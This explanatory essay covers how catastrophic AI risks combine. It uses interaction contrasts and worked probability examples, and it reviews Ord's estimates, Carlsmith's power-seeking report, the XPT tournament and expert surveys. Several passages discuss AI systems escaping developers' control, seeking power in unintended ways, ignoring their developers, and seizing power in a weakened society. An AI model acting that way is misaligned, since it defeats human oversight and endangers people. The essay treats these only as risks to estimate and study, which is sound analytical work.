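# Modeling AI risks that are worse in combination than the sum of their parts

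## What it means for combined risk to exceed the sum

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort it by cause. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, the harm comes from what somebody does with the system, which may work exactly as designed. Conflict covers the ways AI could start or widen a war between states, for instance by leaving commanders less time to check a warning before responding. Combined-risk modelling is the attempt to estimate how much danger it adds when two of these happen together.

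Researchers sort AI risks into categories for convenience, and most of them acknowledge this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that arise from wide deployment across society), but notes that these categories are not mutually exclusive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a similar division and mentions cascades in which misuse enables misalignment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyzes each risk independently, then gives an example that combines them, in which an AI race raises tension between states and an authoritarian regime launches an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that frontier AI risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one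 another", but its scope excludes military AI and therefore most interactions that involve conflict.

### Routes and partial failures

A route is a causal path by which AI could lead to catastrophe, such as misalignment, misuse or conflict. A partial failure is an event along a route that need not be catastrophic by itself, such as losing control of one deployed system, or a military crisis that the two sides might still resolve through talks. Loss-of-control events that fell short of catastrophe have already happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites two from the summer of 2026, one that the UK's AI Security Institute documented and one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a model evaluation.

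The interesting combinations are of partial failures, because humanity can go extinct only once. For example, a developer can lose control of an AI system in the same month as a military crisis. *Compound existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, includes such cases by defining a compound existential risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events, which need not be existential risks themselves.

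### Why the sum is normally a ceiling

Write M for "catastrophe through misalignment" and U for "catastrophe through misuse". The probability that at least one of them happens is

$$P(M \text{ or } U) = P(M) + P(U) - P(M \text{ and } U)$$

The last term removes the outcomes that the first two both count. It cannot be negative, so the left side never exceeds P(M) + P(U). This result, called the union bound, holds for any number of events, whether or not they are correlated. If P(M) and P(U) stay fixed, a stronger positive correlation between the routes enlarges the overlap and lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe.

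Adding up the correct probabilities for every route can overestimate the total risk but not underestimate it, so "more than the sum" must mean something else.

The claim that combined risk exceeds the sum could mean that the separate figures describe each failure in isolation. For example, one analyst might estimate the danger of a loss of control in an otherwise peaceful world, another might estimate the danger of a military crisis in which all the AI systems behave as intended, and a third person might add the two numbers. The total risk can exceed this sum without violating the union bound, because neither number is the probability of catastrophe in the actual world, where the two failures sometimes coincide. Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that have several causes. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*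 compares the joint effect of two exposures with their separate effects "in the absence of the other exposure".

It could also mean that the losses themselves grow. Here there is a complication, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, work through. Expected losses simply add, whether or not the failures are independent:

$$E[L_1 + L_2] = E[L_1] + E[L_2]$$

Dependence can make two severe losses much more likely to occur together without changing the expected total. But this assumes that each expected loss already accounts for how the risks interact. A communications failure does more harm when emergency services are already struggling with a power cut, so an estimate based on an ordinary day would be the wrong figure to add. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against expectations "taken unchanged from isolated scenarios".

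Either way, the mistake is using figures estimated for each risk in isolation when the risks occur together. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with the probability of one defined catastrophe, as long as readers don't confuse that probability with an expected loss.

### The interaction contrast

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example using lung cancer data from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, and 4.50% for those with both exposures. Asbestos alone added 0.56 percentage points, and smoking alone added 0.84. If each had added the same amount regardless of the other, people with both exposures would have had a risk of 1.51%, about a third of their actual risk.

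The gap of 2.99 percentage points is the interaction contrast, which equals the risk with both factors, minus the risk with the first only, minus the risk with the second only, plus the risk with neither. The risk with neither is added back because both of the subtracted risks include it. VanderWeele and Knol call a positive contrast super-additive and a negative one sub-additive. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* describes the same quantity as a difference of differences. Smoking added 3.83 points for people with asbestos exposure and 0.84 for people without it, a difference of 2.99.

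The same bookkeeping works for AI. Let A be "a developer loses control of a deployed system" and B "two nuclear-armed states enter a military crisis", both within some fixed period. Four numbers then describe how dangerous each situation is:

- p₀₀, the probability of catastrophe with neither failure
- p₁₀, the probability with A only
- p₀₁, the probability with B only
- p₁₁, the probability with both

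Write J for the joint probability, P(A and B). Then A occurs without B with probability P(A) − J, B occurs without A with probability P(B) − J, and neither occurs with probability 1 − P(A) − P(B) + J. Multiplying each situation's probability by its own risk and adding gives the total risk R:

$$R = p_{00}\,(1 - P(A) - P(B) + J) + p_{10}\,(P(A) - J) + p_{01}\,(P(B) - J) + p_{11}\,J$$

Now collect everything that multiplies P(A), everything that multiplies P(B) and everything that multiplies J:

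$$R = p_{00} + P(A)\,(p_{10} - p_{00}) + P(B)\,(p_{01} - p_{00}) + J\,(p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00})$$

The first three terms together are the additive prediction, which is the total risk if each failure adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The last term is the joint probability times the interaction contrast. This breakdown does not assume independence, because it only sorts the possible cases.

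### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts. Failures A and B each have a 20% chance of occurring (P(A) = P(B) = 0.2). The risk of catastrophe is zero if neither occurs (p₀₀ = 0), 5% if only one occurs (p₁₀ = p₀₁ = 0.05), and 40% if both occur (p₁₁ = 0.4).

The additive prediction is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 2%. The interaction contrast is 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.3. The total depends on how often the failures coincide. If A and B are independent, J is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the other case below, J is 0.1, so if one failure occurs, the other has a 50% chance of occurring too.

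| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | Probability, A and B independent | Contribution to total | Probability, J = 0.1 | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.64 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| A only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.8% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| B only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.8% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.6% | 0.10 | 4.0% |
| Total | | 1.00 | 3.2% | 1.00 | 5.0% |

The identity gives the same totals: 2% + 0.04 × 0.3 = 3.2%, and 2% + 0.1 × 0.3 = 5%. Even in the independent case, half the risk comes from a situation that arises only 4% of the time.

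The total risk of 3.2% exceeds the 2% sum of the isolated figures without violating the union bound. The probability of a catastrophe in which A is present, including worlds where B is also present, is 0.8% + 1.6% = 2.4%, and the figure for B is the same. These add up to 4.8%, which is above the true total because both include the 1.6% from the double failure. Subtracting it once gives 3.2%. The isolated figures add up to less than the total because they leave out the double failure.

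### Dependence and interaction

Dependence is any departure of the joint probability from P(A) × P(B). Interaction is about how dangerous the pair is once both failures are there. People run the two together, and the identity shows what goes wrong when they do. Compare the total with what it would be under independence:

$$R - R_{\text{independent}} = (J - P(A)\,P(B)) \times \text{interaction contrast}$$

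In the example, that is 0.06 × 0.3, or 1.8 percentage points. So the 5% splits into 2% that the additive prediction already covers, 1.2% from double failures that would happen by coincidence anyway, and 1.8% because the failures tend to happen together.

If the contrast is zero, the right side is zero however dependent the failures are. Suppose p₁₁ were 0.10, exactly 5% plus 5%. The total would be 2% both with independent failures and with J = 0.1, because the added risk from more double failures would cancel the reduction from fewer single ones. An assessor who finds that two AI failures share a cause, or that one tends to follow the other, therefore learns very little about total risk without an estimate of the contrast. With a contrast of 0.3, dependence matters a great deal, since the total in the example could lie anywhere from 2%, if the failures never coincide, to 8%, if they always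 do.

The cancellation assumes that P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, but a causal link between the failures may change them. With J = 0.1, a crisis has a 50% chance if control has failed and a 12.5% chance if it has not, which averages out to the original 20%. But an analyst may have meant 20% as the chance of a crisis *without* any loss of control. If a loss of control then raised it to 50%, the overall chance of a crisis would be 26% and the total would be 5.3%. Even with a zero contrast, the total would rise from 2% to 2.3%, because there would be more crises, each as dangerous as before.

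The identity does not establish causation, because it holds for any four conditional probabilities, even if neither A nor B causes any harm. The difference p₁₀ − p₀₀ is the risk that A adds only if the risks differ because of A and B themselves, an assumption that VanderWeele and Knol also make at the outset for their exposures. An arms race might loosen control over AI systems, provoke crises and raise the danger through other channels. Then p₁₁ would be high even if a loss of control did nothing to make a crisis worse.

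### Three mechanisms

One failure can make another more likely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI race increasing the risk of failures inside organisations, which in turn make malicious use more likely. It also describes AI-enabled cyberattacks making war more likely. The EA Forum entry starts the chain earlier, with climate change raising international tension and so triggering an AI race. In the identity, these effects work through J, and sometimes through P(B), as above, but they do not change the contrast. A common cause can raise J in a similar way. This is a single condition that makes several failures more likely without any of them causing another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the two cases for infrastructure, where several services may fail under similar conditions because they share a weakness, or disruption in one may spread to the next. The total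 risk is the same for a given J, but the remedies differ, since cutting the link between two services does not fix a weakness they share.

One failure can make another more harmful, which raises p₁₁. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats the expected harm from loss of control as depending on the chance that somebody deploys a misaligned system and the harm to expect from a powerful rogue system after that. Conflict could increase both, and doubling each would quadruple the expected harm. A government at war might give a system wider powers, or keep running one that it would have switched off in peacetime. The evidence for this is thin, however, and the paper rates the mechanisms linking conflict to loss of control as less grounded than those for escalation to great-power war or for catastrophic terrorism.

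One failure can disable the defence against another. The EA Forum entry borrows an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg: the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to reroute, and the resulting congestion meant that the airport where the two planes collided could no longer keep separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. That separation normally prevented such collisions.

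Losing a defence can make the combined risk much larger than the sum of the separate risks. In the running example, suppose that losing control of a system (A) would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time without an emergency response, and that the response prevents seven in eight of those catastrophes. The risk with A alone is then 5%, which an analyst would correctly estimate in peacetime. If a military crisis disables the response, the risk rises to 40%, not counting any harm the crisis causes by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a civilian version, in which unreliable emergency communication and reduced trust obstruct the response to military crises, pandemics and infrastructure failures.

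Worse harm and lost defences both raise p₁₁, so the contrast cannot distinguish between them. The *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* guideline similarly cautions that, in medicine, a departure from additivity does not point to any particular biological mechanism. Anyone trying to reduce the risk has to know which one is causing the increase. A second emergency team that a military crisis cannot distract is a good remedy for a lost defence, but it may do much less about a system that can reach more weapons because of a war.

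### When the contrast is zero or negative

The contrast need not be positive. If A and B each have a 5% chance of causing catastrophe by independent means, the risk with both is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. This is slightly below 10% because cases where both would have caused a catastrophe count only once. The contrast is −0.25 percentage points, so independent failures are slightly sub-additive, by an amount too small to matter here. Anyone who claims a contrast of 0.3, or 30 percentage points, needs a mechanism to explain it.

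A strongly negative contrast also needs an explanation. A system that ignores its developers might also ignore a terrorist who tries to use it, in which case misalignment would prevent some kinds of misuse. Or the first failure might prompt a protective response that leaves people better prepared for the second.

Negative *dependence* affects how likely two dangers are to occur together, not how bad the combination would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that catastrophic risks are anti-correlated, in that learning that a takeover by misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unrealistic may increase the probability of catastrophic misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think alignment methods without this side effect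 are possible in principle. If A and B in the running example never coincided, the total would fall to 2%, but the contrast would stay at 0.3 because the combination would be just as dangerous if it did occur.

With three failures, checking the pairs is not enough. Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, studied mortality among 15,903 Greek women in relation to obesity, smoking and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. They measured each interaction relative to the death rate of women with none of the three factors. Every pair was sub-additive when the third factor was absent (−0.30, −0.23 and −0.25). The three-way term was +1.98, and adding it to the pair terms shows that the three factors together exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 1.20. The confidence interval for the 1.20 runs from −0.43 to 2.82, so it is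 poor evidence about diet and smoking, but the calculation shows that three factors can be super-additive together even when every pair is sub-additive. An assessor could therefore test misalignment with misuse, misuse with conflict, and conflict with misalignment, find nothing alarming, and still not know what all three would do at once.

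## Whether published estimates of AI catastrophe count combined failures

None of the estimates discussed here comes with an interaction contrast or the four conditional risks needed to calculate one. Some may still count combined failures, depending on which question the forecaster was answering. In the version of the running example where the failures tend to coincide (J = 0.1), the total risk is 5%, but three analysts who understood this world perfectly could still report very different numbers by answering different questions.

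| Question | Loss of control (A) | Military crisis (B) | Sum or total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk does this failure add in a world without the other? | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| How likely is a catastrophe in which this failure is present? | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| How likely is a catastrophe from any cause? | – | – | 5% |

All of these answers are correct. As before, the figures for each failure alone add up to less than the total, and the figures that include the double failure add up to more. Most published estimates are worded too loosely for a reader to be sure which of these questions the forecaster was answering.

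### Ord's table and its total

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that various causes would lead to existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The figures below come from Hadshar, who wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post by the forum user MichaelA.

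Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics and "unforeseen" human-made risks 1 in 30 each, and a group of other human-made risks, including dystopias and nanotechnology, 1 in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and naturally arising pandemics and the remaining natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 each. His total was 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

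The rows add up to 19.0%. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 17.8%, which is 1 in 5.6 and rounds to 1 in 6. Independence and rounding are enough to explain Ord's total, so the shortfall from 19.0% to 16.7% isn't evidence that the risks make one another less likely. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, so the AI row alone could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly narrow.

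It is also unclear what the AI row covers. MichaelA lists several candidates: systems that don't try to follow their operators' wishes, systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, and systems that create danger as a by-product, for example by destabilising nuclear strategies. The 1 in 10 could cover all of these or only some, with the others either negligible or left unestimated. A nuclear war that began because AI had unsettled a deterrent might therefore be counted in the AI row, the nuclear row, both or neither.

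Ord discusses combined risks directly in chapter 6, and *A critique of The Precipice* credits him with a "very solid mathematical treatment of how multiple risks combine into an overall risk". He also discusses existential risk factors, which are conditions that raise the chance of existential catastrophe without threatening it directly. The critique gives the example of a nuclear exchange that humanity survives but that leaves it more vulnerable to other dangers. This is an interaction in the sense used here, but the table has no row for it. Ord also thinks the total would be about twice as high if humanity made no special effort to address these risks, so how seriously people respond would affect many of the rows at once.

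The chapter's rule for allocating resources works poorly when risks interact. If several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more so, Ord would allocate resources in proportion to each one's contribution to total risk. *Total existential risk*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, compares risks in the same terms. In the running example, preventing every military crisis while leaving the chance of a loss of control at 20% would cut the total from 5% to 1%, so crises contribute 4 points. By the same reasoning, loss of control also contributes 4 points, and the two contributions add up to 8 points of a 5% risk. If there were also an unrelated risk of 4%, the rule would give it a third of the budget and give crises and loss of control the other two thirds, although eliminating both would remove only about 5 points and eliminating either one alone would remove 4.

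This may be part of what bothers critics of hazard-by-hazard prioritisation. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that people in effective altruism mostly pick out the most important hazards and then look for tractable and neglected solutions to them. Ord's mathematics doesn't require this approach, but a table with one number per hazard encourages it.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI follows a single route from start to finish. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Hadshar reproduces his first four premises:

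1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, perhaps causing over $1 trillion of damage (65%).

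These probabilities multiply to 13.5%. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, so the remaining steps, from a very expensive disaster to a permanent one, must multiply to about 37%.

The calculation contains no misuse or conflict routes, so it has no interaction term between routes. But wars and terrorist attacks can still affect it through the premises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a military crisis, which would raise the probability of the second premise from 75% to 100%, the fourth from 60% to 85%, and the remaining steps from 30% to 65%. These average 80%, 65% and 37%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. Using these averages in the full calculation gives 5.0%. Calculating each case separately gives 14.4% with a crisis and 3.5% without, for a weighted average of 5.7%.

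The extra 0.7 points arise because the crisis makes several steps more likely in the same worlds. Carlsmith's method can account for this, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. If there are strong incentives to deploy, a crisis is somewhat more likely to be under way, so the later premises should get somewhat higher probabilities. But an assessor has to remember to make that adjustment at every step. Someone who assumes peacetime conditions for every premise would get 3.5% in this example, more than a third below the correct 5.7%.

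### What the XPT totals can and cannot show

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast long-run risks. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 were experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts. FRI couldn't wait to score forecasts against outcomes after 2030, so for those questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

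FRI asked about the total risk of catastrophe separately instead of deriving it from the parts, so the tournament looks like a natural test for interaction. The medians below are for superforecasters' estimates of risk by 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
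| Sum of the rows | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Stated total | 9.05% | 1% |

The stated total for catastrophe exceeds the sum by 1.07 points, and for extinction it is more than double the sum. These differences don't support the conclusion that superforecasters expect the risks to be worse in combination.

The total is larger than the sum of the rows, which is the opposite of what double-counting joint catastrophes would produce. FRI asked how likely AI was to *cause* human extinction, which is closer to the 4.5% question at the top of this section than to the 1% question. If a forecaster counts a joint AI and nuclear catastrophe under both headings, the interaction makes the sum larger than the total. XPT teams did discuss scenarios that would fit under two headings. Hadshar's summary of their arguments includes nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways an AI system might kill people. By the union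 bound, a total above the sum means that some catastrophes are missing from the rows. These might be joint catastrophes that forecasters blamed on no single cause, but the gap could also exist because the total covers every possible cause of mass death and the four rows don't. A conventional war or runaway climate change could kill a tenth of humanity without belonging to any of them.

Median estimates for separate causes also don't necessarily sum to the median total, even when no forecaster believes the causes interact. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the risk from two causes and add the two numbers. One gives 1% and 6%, another gives 6% and 1%, and the last gives 1% and 1%. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians sum to 2%. But the forecasters' totals are 7%, 7% and 2%, so the median total is 7%. The discrepancy can also go the other way. If the three give 5% and 5%, 5%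 and 0%, and 0% and 5%, the medians sum to 10% but the median total is 5%.

The size of this effect depends on how alike each person's answers are across topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that predictions were highly correlated, with people who gave higher figures for AI also tending to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risk. If everybody had ranked in the same order on every question, the medians would have added exactly, so a high correlation probably shrinks the discrepancy. But this correlation between opinions is no evidence that an AI failure makes a nuclear war more likely, because some people are gloomier than others about everything.

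Another problem with the biological row is that its figure comes from a single survey after the main tournament. FRI left the subject out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing it could spread dangerous information. Not every participant answered the survey, and those who did hadn't debated the question in teams first. The 1.8% is also the sum of two medians, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones.

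The experts' figures are even less useful for this purpose. Their median for catastrophe from any cause was 20%, but the 12% for AI comes from only 30 AI specialists, so subtracting one from the other would mix two groups of people. All of these numbers may also be sensitive to wording. One reader of the announcement pointed out that in FRI's separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants. Even so, a gap of one percentage point is poor evidence for a claim about how dangers interact.

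The XPT did produce some conditional forecasts. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. These increases show how much the forecasters' worries depend on the technology arriving. To get an interaction contrast, FRI would have had to ask about AI risk with and without some other failure, such as a nuclear crisis.

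### Surveys of AI researchers, and the 2026 Delphi study

AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers, such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ask about the danger from AI as a whole. Respondents can include combined failures, such as misaligned systems in wartime, only if they think of them, and their answers don't show whether they included them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that few earlier surveys compared AI risks with one another, and set out to do so.

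The study recruited 272 experts for three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. In the Delphi method, people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the XPT's.

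On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average estimate, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If exactly 18 risks had a 10% chance each and were independent, it would be 85%. If the same few disasters lay behind all of the ratings, it could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues don't choose between these cases. They caution in a footnote that readers should not infer a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because the study did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are likely correlated. This caution is right, but it means the study gives no estimate of J, let alone of the contrast.

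The ratings may well include some interactions without showing them. One of the 24 risks is competitive dynamics, which the study defines as an AI race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. A race doesn't kill a million people by itself, so the 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm it was given must include harm from what it leads to. Some of that harm presumably appears again under dangerous capabilities or weapons. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of their categories, and they list overlapping and interacting risks among the study's limitations. Adding up the 24 figures would therefore count some disasters several times.

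The experts also rated the risks in a second scenario, in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Every risk became less severe, and both dangerous capabilities and weapons fell to 12%. Both risks are lower in this scenario and nobody knows which scenario will happen, so the two are statistically dependent. If the scenarios are equally likely and the two risks are independent within each, the chance of both catastrophes is 3.0%, compared with 2.8% from multiplying their average probabilities. The difference is small, though this is only one common cause.

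Saeri and colleagues come closest to describing an interaction when they discuss who should address AI risks. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which should provide two layers of protection. But competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules, so both layers may weaken at once. This is a lost defence of the kind described earlier, with competition as the common cause. The study doesn't estimate how much this matters.

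### Two arguments that the whole is worse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI harms compound. It contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with the accumulative hypothesis, on which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh criticizes a way of thinking she finds in Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive moment and does not apply it to a series of events that are terrible only in total.

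Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. By then AI-generated propaganda has wrecked public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust official information riot instead of cooperating, governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She argues that none of the earlier problems looked existential by itself, and that a sturdier society might have recovered from the blackout.

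Kasirzadeh's hypothesis relies on thresholds, which can produce a positive contrast. Suppose society collapses once disruption passes 10 units. Two disruptions of 6 units are each survivable but together cause a collapse, so the risk is zero with either one and 100% with both, and the contrast is +1. If each disruption were 12 units, either would be enough to cause a collapse, and the contrast would be −1 because the second adds nothing. Whether accumulation makes the combination worse than the sum therefore depends on how close society is to the threshold, which can't be determined from the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful by calling for simulations and monitoring of critical thresholds, but she leaves both, along with the modelling of feedback loops, to later work.

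Bales (2025) makes the comparison more explicitly in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do in isolation, and the result will be catastrophic. The second claim is superadditivity, applied to the amount of harm instead of the probability of a catastrophe.

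Bales supports this claim by arguing that some harms leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can breed unrest that weakens the state. Responding to one emergency uses up resources, much as Covid left British hospitals at peak times with little capacity for anything else. Rich people who can shield themselves from the damage have less reason to fix it, and disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Bales also argues that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society weakened in these ways. If people have already handed over much of their power to machines, a system needs less capability and less ambition to seize the rest.

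The mechanism is believable, and it gives a reason to expect a positive contrast rather than zero. But Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he chooses scenarios accordingly. He notes that interactions can also help, for instance when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he sets such cases aside because he is interested in worlds where things go badly wrong. That is reasonable for a threat model, but an estimate has to count the helpful interactions too. His third claim also doesn't require the interactions to affect whether the catastrophe happens. He mentions this stronger condition but decides not to impose it. So somebody could accept the whole model and still think the contrast for the *probability* of catastrophe is zero.

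### Developers' own assessments

AI companies also publish assessments in the system cards and risk reports that accompany their models. Kasirzadeh argues that AI risk assessment is fragmented, with methods confined to their own domains and frameworks for social risks kept separate from those for catastrophic risks, and that dangers can build up in the gaps. Her text dates from January 2025, so it doesn't cover how developers' 2026 reports treat combinations of risks.

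A reader can check whether any such document assesses risks jointly by looking at whether the developer's findings in one category can change the verdict in another. Suppose a developer tolerates up to 2% of added risk per category. In the running example, loss of control and military crisis each add 1% in isolation, so both pass, but the actual risk is 5%. A developer who assessed them jointly would ask whether a model that might escape its controls is still acceptable when it is also good at cyberattacks that could start a crisis. A document can cover both categories in great detail without addressing this question.

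| Source | What it estimates or claims | How it combines routes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from each cause, and in total | Separate rows; total fits independence with rounding | No term in the table; chapter 6 discusses risk factors |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | One route, as a product of conditional probabilities | Implicit, if the conditioning is done carefully |
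| XPT, as reported by Hadshar | Catastrophe and extinction by cause, with a separate total | Left to each forecaster | Implicit in the total |
| AI Impacts surveys | Danger from AI as a whole | Left to each respondent | Implicit |
| Saeri and colleagues | Severity of 24 AI risks over five years | Not combined | No term; some probably implicit within the ratings |
| Kasirzadeh | Collapse through accumulated disruptions | Feedback between social systems | Explicit, without a number |
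| Bales | Catastrophe through interacting harms | Loss of society's capacity to respond | Explicit, without a number |

### Would adding a term count interactions twice?

A forecaster who gives a probability of catastrophe by 2100 is supposed to have considered everything, including wars that coincide with AI failures. If so, adding an interaction term to these figures would count the same danger twice. Bales notes a related difficulty in a footnote, where he says that attributing harm to particular factors requires care to avoid double counting, but he doesn't think his argument depends on resolving it.

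The objection is right about what the numbers mean. Only figures estimated in isolation need an added term for the interaction. The 5% in the running example is already the total probability of catastrophe, so adding the 3 points from the interaction would wrongly give 8%. The same applies to the XPT's 9.05% and to any survey answer about AI as a whole. Adding a term to figures like the 4.5% would be even worse, because their sum is already too high.

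A question can cover combined failures even if the person answering never thinks of them, so the objection can't establish that forecasters considered them. Hadshar's summary of the main arguments in the XPT covers timelines, the ways AI could kill people, its incentives to do so, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether it would be misaligned and whether humans would give it power. None of the arguments listed is about an AI failure that happens during some other emergency. This is weak evidence that forecasters overlooked combinations, since a summary leaves things out and people may weigh considerations that they never write down. But it makes it hard to assume that the estimates account for all the interactions.

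If forecasters did overlook combined failures, an assessor would still do better to get the component risks from the same people and rebuild the total from those than to add a term to their total, because nobody knows how much of that term the total already includes. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% for catastrophe overall, but her probabilities for the components are those in the running example, which imply 5%. She might resolve the contradiction by raising the total or by deciding that 40% was too high for the double failure. Either way, the correction comes from her own judgments and doesn't count any risk twice.

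The objection also applies only to the total. Even with an accurate estimate of 5%, a government couldn't tell whether preventing military crises would lower the risk by 1 percentage point or 4. If the two failures never interacted and each added 2.5 points, the total would still be 5%, but preventing crises would remove only half of it.

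## Interaction terms and the scale on which they are measured

An assessor needs a formula that turns a list of failures into a risk to calculate total risk from its components or to predict the effect of preventing one failure. Statisticians usually use a regression model, which adds up weighted contributions from each factor. If two factors might interact, they include a product term, which depends on the two factors multiplied together.

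Let A equal 1 if a developer has lost control of a system and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for a military crisis. The simplest model with a product term is

$$p = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 B + b_3 AB$$

AB equals 1 only when both failures are present. The risk with neither failure is therefore b₀, the risk with A only is b₀ + b₁, the risk with B only is b₀ + b₂, and the risk with both is b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃. Solving for b₃ gives p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is the interaction contrast. In the running example, b₃ is 0.3.

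This model can predict risks above 100%, so for yes-or-no outcomes researchers more often use logistic regression. It models the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 AB$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so β₃ is zero when the two failures together multiply the odds by the product of their separate effects. It measures a departure from multiplication, while b₃ measures one from addition. Basten, van Tuijl and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*, complain that researchers often choose between the two for convenience, using the additive version by default for continuous outcomes and the multiplicative one for yes-or-no outcomes.

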